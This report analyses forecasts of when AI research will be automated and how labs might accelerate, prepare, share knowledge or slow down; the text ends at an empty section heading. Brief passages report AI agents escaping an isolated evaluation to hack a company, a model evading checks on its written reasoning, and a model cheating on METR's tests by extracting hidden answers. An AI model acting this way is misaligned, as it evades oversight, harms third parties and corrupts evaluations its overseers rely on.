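# How expected arrival dates for automated AI research affect what AI labs should do

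## What is being forecast, and what can a lab do about it?

Artificial intelligence research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. The labs that build the most advanced systems, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, give a growing share of that work to AI systems. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Other forecasters expect such a system much later, some in the 2040s or after. These expected arrival dates, or "timelines", matter to labs because much of what a lab can do about automated research takes years.

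A lab that expects automated research in 2028 can finish safeguards it has already begun, tighten its security and perhaps talk to its rivals, but it cannot wait for a decade of basic research on AI safety or for a new international institution. A lab that expects it in 2045 can wait for both, and its current rivals may no longer exist by then. If the 2028 forecast is too early, the first lab may have cut corners to win a race that wasn't happening, or spent money on defences against systems that nobody yet knows how to build. The second lab's risk is that automated research arrives before its safeguards are ready. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns governments of this second mistake. It argues that new laws, institutions and physical defences can take years of work, so a government that starts on them only when the capabilities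 exist will finish too late. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the warning comes partly from people who are automating AI research.

### The work that AI systems would take over

Using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI sorts the work of its research staff into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, suppose a team suspects that its language model would do better at mathematics if the training data held more worked proofs. Someone has to decide whether to spend computing time on this idea rather than another. The team then designs a test, such as training two small models that differ only in their share of proofs. Engineers write the code and assemble the two datasets, then start the training runs and watch for crashes. When the runs end, the team analyses the scores to judge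 whether the gap is real and would persist in a much larger model. Finally, the team tells its colleagues, and the company either adds the change to its main training run or drops it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the same work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. Participants in the July 2025 workshop that led to the study, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, already described heavy use of AI for engineering. Automation of the scientists' work has progressed much less, so the phrase "automated AI research" can cover very different systems.

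### From intern to full automation

Forecasts attach dates to at least four different milestones. The example tasks below continue the invented case of the mathematics data.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days | Code and run the two-model comparison that a researcher has specified, and report the scores |
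| Automated coder | Replace all the human programmers of an AI project | Build and maintain all the software that trains and tests the company's models |
| Automated AI researcher | Carry out research projects at the level of a human researcher | Work out why the model is weak at mathematics, propose a remedy, test it and defend the result |
| Full automation of AI R&D | Every research and engineering task needed to build the next generation of systems | Set the year's research programme, divide the computing power and produce the successor model |

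"Intern" is OpenAI's term, and "automated coder" comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies define the automated AI researcher differently. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is a researcher that works under human supervision, which is much less than full automation, so a forecaster who expects full automation in the 2030s does not necessarily disagree with OpenAI.

Progress on the lower milestones is also a weak guide to the upper ones. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks in a similar order, from software engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) for either of the top two levels. They add that evidence about the top level may appear only shortly before full automation. A lab that waits for such evidence before preparing may therefore get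 very little notice.

### What OpenAI has claimed

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level system and March 2028 for a full AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

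The supporting figures mostly describe how much the staff use the system. By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code with some independence) worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This measures how much work people hand over, and eWeek points out that it does not show how many researchers the agents could replace. The evidence on results is more modest. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

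OpenAI published better numbers on 18 November in its *Research acceleration* follow-up on the "jagged frontier". It estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the software that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds a rate of 58% for analysis and lists research judgment and experiment planning among the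 remaining weaknesses.

An agent that fails most half-day tasks when working alone can still count as an intern under OpenAI's definition, because the definition assumes human direction and sets no success rate. The figures don't support the stronger reading of "intern" as a junior colleague who finishes three-day assignments unaided.

Who comes up with the ideas is probably a better sign of how far away the upper milestones are. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI launched in September, the researchers who ran the initial, large-scale stage of training credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, Infobae reports that some of the same group had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people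 with every idea they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. OpenAI rates the new model "High" for AI self-improvement on its internal risk scale, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

The step beyond the automated researcher is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Although OpenAI has a target date, it admits in its September post that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to a full and aligned version of RSI.

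Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that pursues other goals. Automated research makes alignment harder to achieve and loss of control harder to prevent, because a misaligned system could corrupt the successor it helps to build, and fewer people would be following the work closely enough to notice.

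Some early evidence suggests that the worry is practical. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete a cybersecurity evaluation in isolation from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Chan and colleagues cite the incident as an illustration. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading checks on its written reasoning, according to OpenAI's safety documentation, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

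### Date, speed and lead

People arguing about timelines often conflate three quantities: when a capability arrives, how fast AI progresses afterwards, and how far the leading developer is ahead of the next.

The arrival date is the date by which a stated capability is expected to exist. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution or the median of one. The date refers to capability inside a lab, and outsiders may notice it only months later because companies often use new models internally before releasing them.

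People who agree on when AI research will be automated can still disagree sharply about how fast progress will be afterwards. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, most participants expected AI to do more and more AI research. Some expected each improvement to speed up the next until progress became explosive, while others expected a plateau, or a steady pace limited by the tasks still left to humans. Chan and colleagues also treat timing and speed as separate questions. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028, and then ask whether automation would set off an "intelligence explosion", their term for years of progress compressed into months or less.

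The date of automation and the speed of progress afterwards can combine in any way. If automation comes in 2028 and progress stays near its present pace, a lab has little time to prepare but can still fix mistakes as they appear. If it comes in 2045 and progress then accelerates sharply, the lab has nearly two decades to prepare but may have only weeks to fix mistakes, so the late date is reassuring only if the lab uses those decades to prepare.

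The lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Its importance depends on speed, and simple arithmetic shows how. Suppose a follower travels the same path as the leader, L months behind, and that progress runs at s times today's pace. The gap between their systems, counted in months of progress at today's pace, is then

gap = s × L.

If one lab leads another by three months and progress continues at today's pace, the follower is three months of progress behind. If research automation makes progress ten times faster, the same three-month lead amounts to thirty months of progress at today's pace. This calculation ignores theft, imitation and any burst of effort by the follower, all of which would narrow the gap. Still, it explains why a lead that hardly matters today could look decisive to a lab that expects rapid acceleration.

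A lead also gives a cautious developer time for safety work. A lab that is three months ahead can pause development for two months to do that work and still be in front, provided its rival does not speed up in the meantime. A lab with no lead cannot pause without falling behind, no matter when it expects automated research to arrive.

### Four things a lab can do

A lab can **accelerate** by putting more money, computing power and staff into reaching the next milestone sooner. This brings the arrival date forward and may lengthen the lab's lead. OpenAI's pursuit of its 2028 target is a clear example, and one of the company's reasons is that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

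A lab can **prepare** by having technical safeguards, security and emergency procedures in place when a capability arrives. Preparation need not change the arrival date. At OpenAI, researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and partly because existing staff moved to this work.

A lab can **share knowledge** with rivals, governments or the public. How much this shortens its lead depends on what it shares. A chart of success rates gives a competitor little to copy, but a new training method may shorten the lead by months. OpenAI publishes indicators of the first kind and argues that the law should require every leading lab to do so, but it reserves the right to withhold information for security and commercial confidentiality.

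A lab can also **slow down**, alone or together with others. A lab that slows down alone loses some of its lead. If all the leading labs slow down equally, none loses its position, but each needs some assurance that the others are slowing down too. OpenAI has acted alone. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, resuming only after it had cut off their internet access. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules at the same time as OpenAI, his employer, was describing how much faster its research had become.

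A lab can combine all four, and OpenAI did so within a few months, but the combinations can work against each other. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments after early signs that the model had dangerous hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, where an increase offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction slowed work on one model but left the total volume of these experiments almost unchanged. OpenAI concluded that any discussion of pace should also cover what labs do with the computing power that a restriction frees.

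## How are arrival dates estimated, and why do they differ?

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target the company set for itself. Forecasters mostly use one of four methods to estimate when such a system will exist. They extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems complete, model how automation feeds back into research, ask experts for probabilities, or study the figures that AI companies publish about their own work. Their dates range from 2027 to after 2100. Much of this spread exists because forecasters are predicting different milestones, but they also disagree about how much success on tests carries over to research.

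### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the trend that many other forecasts build on. METR measures a system's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the system completes with 50% success. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system usually finishes several times faster than the person.

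The inputs are more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs the AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

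P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes 80%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the fit uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. METR then plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and estimates how long the horizon takes to double.

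Estimates of how fast AI capabilities are growing depend on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dror Poleg, using METR's later results file, reports a doubling time of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. With the enlarged set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

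METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026. It could give only a lower bound because its tests were running out of difficult tasks, and it now marks every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR published a successor to its old chart on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

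The method is weakest on long tasks. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. Cheating has made the measurements less reliable still. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tried in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

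Estimated arrival dates also depend on the shape of the curve. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve also looks exponential early on, so the data cannot show where growth would level off.

### A worked extrapolation

The following calculation is illustrative. It asks when AI systems might complete tasks that take a person 500 working hours, or about three months. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

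arrival date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target length / starting horizon).

The 500-hour target is about 31 times longer than 16 hours, so reaching it takes about five doublings. METR's 80% horizon for the same model was about 3.1 hours, and reaching the target from there takes a little over seven doublings.

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doubling time | Arrival of 500-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
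| 16 hours at 50% success | 89 days | Mid-2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success | Four months | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours at 50% success | Seven months | Early 2029 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success | Four months | About August 2028 |

The doubling time matters most, since it moves the date by about 20 months. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If the true horizon were 2.3 times longer, the date would be about five months earlier, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about nine months.

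The choice of units can matter more than either. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* projects that a 12-hour horizon, doubling every seven months, will reach a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 clock hours. With a 40-hour working week, the same assumptions give early 2027, spring 2028 and mid-2030.

METR's hours also reflect how long tasks take testers who, much like new hires, start without background knowledge. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an estimate that someone who already knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. In that case, three months of an insider's work would correspond to as many as 5,000 hours on METR's scale. That would add 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, and move the late-2027 date to around the end of 2028.

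A second kind of data supports the four-month figure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, and Naam notes that a rise of about five points has coincided with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch AI estimates growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months. This evidence is only partly independent, because the index is also built from benchmark results.

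### Modelling how research gets automated

The AI Futures Project, which introduced the automated-coder milestone, models both the trend and its causes. Its forecasters start by projecting a leading lab's computing power and research staff. They estimate how these inputs lengthen METR's time horizon, then judge what horizon a system would need to replace all the programmers on an AI project. As coding agents improve, research in the model speeds up, so later milestones arrive sooner. A further stage covers research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The forecasters run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which produces a probability distribution for each milestone's arrival date.

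In spring 2026, the group's leading forecasters gave median arrival dates for the automated coder between 2028 and 2030. In November, METR assessed research inside Anthropic and found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this assessment led many people to shorten their timelines. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could delay it.

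The model's weakest input is the horizon that an automated coder needs. Nobody has seen such a system, so the forecasters have to guess. If the horizon doubles every four months, someone who thinks the coder needs a horizon 16 times longer will expect it 16 months later. Problems with METR's measurements also affect the model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version of the model by one of METR's researchers. That version is easier to check, but it forecasts near-full automation of AI R&D, a more demanding milestone, so its dates do not directly test the automated-coder forecast.

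### Asking experts and forecasters

Surveys and forecasting platforms base their estimates on people's judgement. The organiser defines a capability, asks each person for a date or a probability, and combines the answers, usually by taking the median. Most of the questions are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people. Few are specifically about automating AI research.

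The research group AI Impacts surveys thousands of researchers who publish on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, summarises the survey's latest results. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the technology. Both estimates are from 2023, so they predate nearly all the systems behind the recent acceleration in METR's trend.

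The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions, gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and their unconditional median would be later.

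Anyone can submit and revise predictions on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. In July 2026, its combined forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts of this kind have moved from about 50 years away to about five.

Small changes to a question can produce very different answers. Sarma and colleagues found that framing the same definition differently can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Respondents also seem to have no settled view of how the milestones relate. The AI Impacts medians imply that machines could outperform people at every task in 2047, but that employers would need another 69 years to finish adopting them. It is hard to see why adoption would take that long.

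### What companies report about themselves

AI companies can observe automation in their own work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI R&D its Claude models do with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By May, AI systems were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, up from low single digits in January 2025.

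A straight line extended through the index's two points reaches 50% in January 2027 and 100% late that year. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Neither projection deserves much confidence, because the work that AI systems have not yet taken over is probably the hardest to automate. OpenAI makes the same point about its own data and expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

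OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday counts running time. iXBT reports that the November update gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once.

Running time is an input, so a slow agent adds more to the total than a fast one doing the same job, and four agents trying the same idea count four times. This input tracks progress only loosely. In the index figures above, agent time per researcher rose elevenfold, but OpenAI's capability index grew only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of the trend. Some of the benefit may come later, since research done this autumn will feed into future models. Even so, a lab that projected its arrival date from agent hours would badly overestimate its speed.

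### How medians of 2028 and 2050 can coexist

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, spring 2026 | Automated coder | 2028 to 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
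| AI Impacts, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

An automated coder only has to write software for an AI project. The system that the Forecasting Research Institute describes must also outperform strong lawyers, teachers and managers at their jobs. Someone could therefore expect the coder in 2029 and the more general system in 2050 without contradicting themselves.

Estimates also differ in how reliable they require AI to be. A 50% success rate may be enough for a lab that can launch many attempts at once and easily test the results. The lab needs a much higher rate if each attempt uses weeks of computing power, or if a subtle mistake could corrupt the next model. Trends at a 50% success rate are therefore most informative about work that is easy to repeat and check.

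Agreeing on definitions would not remove all the disagreement. Someone who expects an automated coder in 2029 and broad AGI in 2050 must believe that two decades of work remain after programmers have been replaced, which is hard to reconcile with the view that automated research will greatly accelerate progress. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

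### How earlier forecasts fared

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts of automated AI research, because it hasn't happened. Forecasts of AI test results offer some evidence of how accurate such forecasts are, and some of them have been too high and others too low.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the leaders of the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated how fast AI would progress that year. One of its curves put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, according to a discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). One commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Another pointed out that the best score on a well-known programming benchmark was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. In early 2026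 the project's leaders graded their 2025 predictions and concluded that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The commenter was right about 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of 3.1 hours the following March, more than seven times what GPT-5 had reached about seven months earlier. That put METR's measurements only a few months behind a curve that had looked refuted.

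Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a similar miss. He had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling and thought it might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year later than in his fast scenario.

Other forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had to revise her predictions for software agents after one month because progress had overtaken them, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert substantially underestimates progress, judging by recent benchmark results. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026,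 according to thezvi. METR's team did not expect the acceleration it later found at Anthropic.

Survey estimates have also shifted quickly. Between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. A lab that had planned around the first survey would have lost more than a decade of expected preparation time in one year. Nearly all the revisions that Sarma and colleagues reviewed were towards earlier dates, whether they came from surveys, forecasting platforms or models based on computing power. This is some reason to expect the dates to keep moving earlier, but forecasters read one another's work and respond to the same new AI systems, so they may share the same errors.

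### From test tasks to real research

All the forecasts of early arrival assume that AI able to complete long test tasks will also be able to do research. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a program can score most of the results. Research often has none of these properties. A scientist who wonders why a model is weak at mathematics may not know what a good answer would look like, and may need months to find out whether a promising answer is right. METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than paid work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

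In the November update, METR tried some messier work. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a similar weakness on a benchmark of valuable professional work that includes AI self-improvement, where the best model scored 12%. New benchmarks usually start with low scores because their designers choose tasks that current models fail, so the 12% is weak evidence about how soon models will improve.

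Naam's objection is harder to answer because it is based on records of real work. He uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's tasks to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons projected from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by more than a factor of 100. He also finds OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either projection implied.

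The size of the gap depends partly on his choice of 80%. A rough check is to draw the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints. Extending the resulting horizons to 500 hours, as in the earlier example, gives the last column.

| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time | 500-hour tasks |
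|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | Early 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | About 2043 |

The dates in the last column are not forecasts, because they come from a crude fit to two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to the agents. Still, at 50% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks doubled almost as quickly as in METR's trend. At 80% success, it hardly changed, because agents got much better at long tasks but continued to fail at some short ones. The same records can therefore support an arrival date near 2030 or one in the 2040s, depending on how often a lab needs its agents to succeed.

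At a 50% success rate, the gap between METR's and OpenAI's measurements is less of a problem for the short forecasts than Naam's ratios suggest. METR's 16 hours is about seven times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, and a tenfold difference between newcomers and insiders could explain all of that. But METR's measurement is seven months older, so this comparison understates the gap that METR's trend implies. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates from Anthropic's internal index that the strongest models can now handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If he means at 50% success, the gap is 14- to 18-fold, and the insiders' advantage would explain only part of it.

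Companies' internal evidence could settle some of this, but outsiders can rarely check it. Staff surveys are particularly weak evidence. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it revealed little about the overall risk. In October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because individual productivity differs from the speed of the whole company. OpenAI asked its researchers more probing questions about what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions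 were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. People who believed that agents made them 12 times as productive would presumably offer more.

Giving independent evaluators access to a lab's internal information helps, but estimates remain uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the work.

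The evidence does not support planning around a particular month or even year. If current trends continue, AI systems would reach 50% success on well-specified tasks that take a person three months between mid-2027 and early 2029. The plausible range for completing research projects reliably and without help in a real company begins around 2028 and extends into the 2040s. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly considers it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. A lab cannot rule out the early end of the range, and its estimate could be badly out of date within a year if the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four months.

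Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider a late date if they see signs such as an AI system completing multiweek software projects on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research. These signs may not appear together. Anthropic's index could pass 50% in early 2027 if it keeps rising at its recent pace, while OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

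## How much would progress speed up once research is automated?

Two labs that expect automated research in 2028 should plan differently if one thinks progress will then double in speed and the other thinks it will become ten times faster. Progress at Anthropic already seems to be about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI systems help its researchers. Whether full automation would make progress much faster depends on a feedback loop that nobody has yet observed at full strength.

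### The loop and its frictions

The loop starts when AI systems do enough research to count as extra staff. The larger workforce finds improvements that make the next systems more capable or cheaper to run, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into AI systems. A lab can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

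OpenAI's computing power could support a workforce of about 20 million automated researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 20 million, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and OpenAI would have to stop serving customers to put the whole workforce on research.

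Four things slow the loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and data, which may not grow as fast as the workforce. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything that depends on them. And some processes are slow, such as training runs that last months.

### A model of diminishing returns

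Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for the first friction, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how output changes with labour. Doubling labour doubles output when λ = 1 and less than doubles it when λ is lower. The exponent β describes how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If β is positive and E stays constant, the growth rate of A falls over time.

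Full automation changes this because better software now means more labour. If an improvement halves the cost of running an AI researcher, the lab can run twice as many. If it makes the systems more capable instead, the lab gets better researchers, and Chan and colleagues assume, with some misgivings, that the gain in labour is proportional in this case too. E is then a constant multiple of A, and the equation becomes

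growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1, and fades when they are below 1.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of the central estimates for three subfields of AI research in a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for AI training efficiency. The table shows the same calculation for two other cases.

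| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 41 months | Same as today's |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 115% | 75 months | 0.3 times today's |

In the top row, progress becomes more than ten times as fast as today just before the ninth doubling, so what now takes a year then takes about five weeks. In the bottom row, the lab makes the same total improvement, but it takes more than six years and progress slows throughout.

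Progress can still speed up temporarily when r is below 1. The calculation starts at today's pace, so it leaves out the jump in the workforce when automation arrives. Suppose the effective workforce suddenly grows tenfold, with λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0. The pace jumps to 10^0.8, or 6.3 times today's, and then declines. By the time it returns to today's level, the lab has made five years' worth of software progress in a little over two years. A lab that ruled out rapid progress because it believed r was below 1 could therefore be unprepared for it.

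### How uncertain the estimates of r are

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all of which imply acceleration. The 90% credible intervals (ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability, given the model and data) are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which progress fades.

The λ of 1.40 is particularly suspect. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2.6, even though Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort as a friction. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 removes the acceleration. The estimate may be high because labs' computing power grew along with their staff during the period the data cover. An analysis that attributes all the progress to researchers would then overstate what they can do when computing power stays fixed.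 Some software advances also bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings fairly small gains when a lab has little computing power for training.

Correcting other errors would raise estimates of r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial stage of training and improvements in the tools agents use. They may also undervalue capability, since a very large number of mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant researcher. The measure of labour could be wrong in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count people who have published in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields.

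Applying the equation so far outside its historical range is also a problem. Economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year. If the doublings in the top row of the table kept getting shorter, they would add up to infinite progress after about 19 months, less than two months after the pace reached eleven times today's. That is impossible, so some limit must take over, but the equation doesn't predict when. The 17-month figure is best read as an illustration of how strongly small differences in λ and β compound.

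### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

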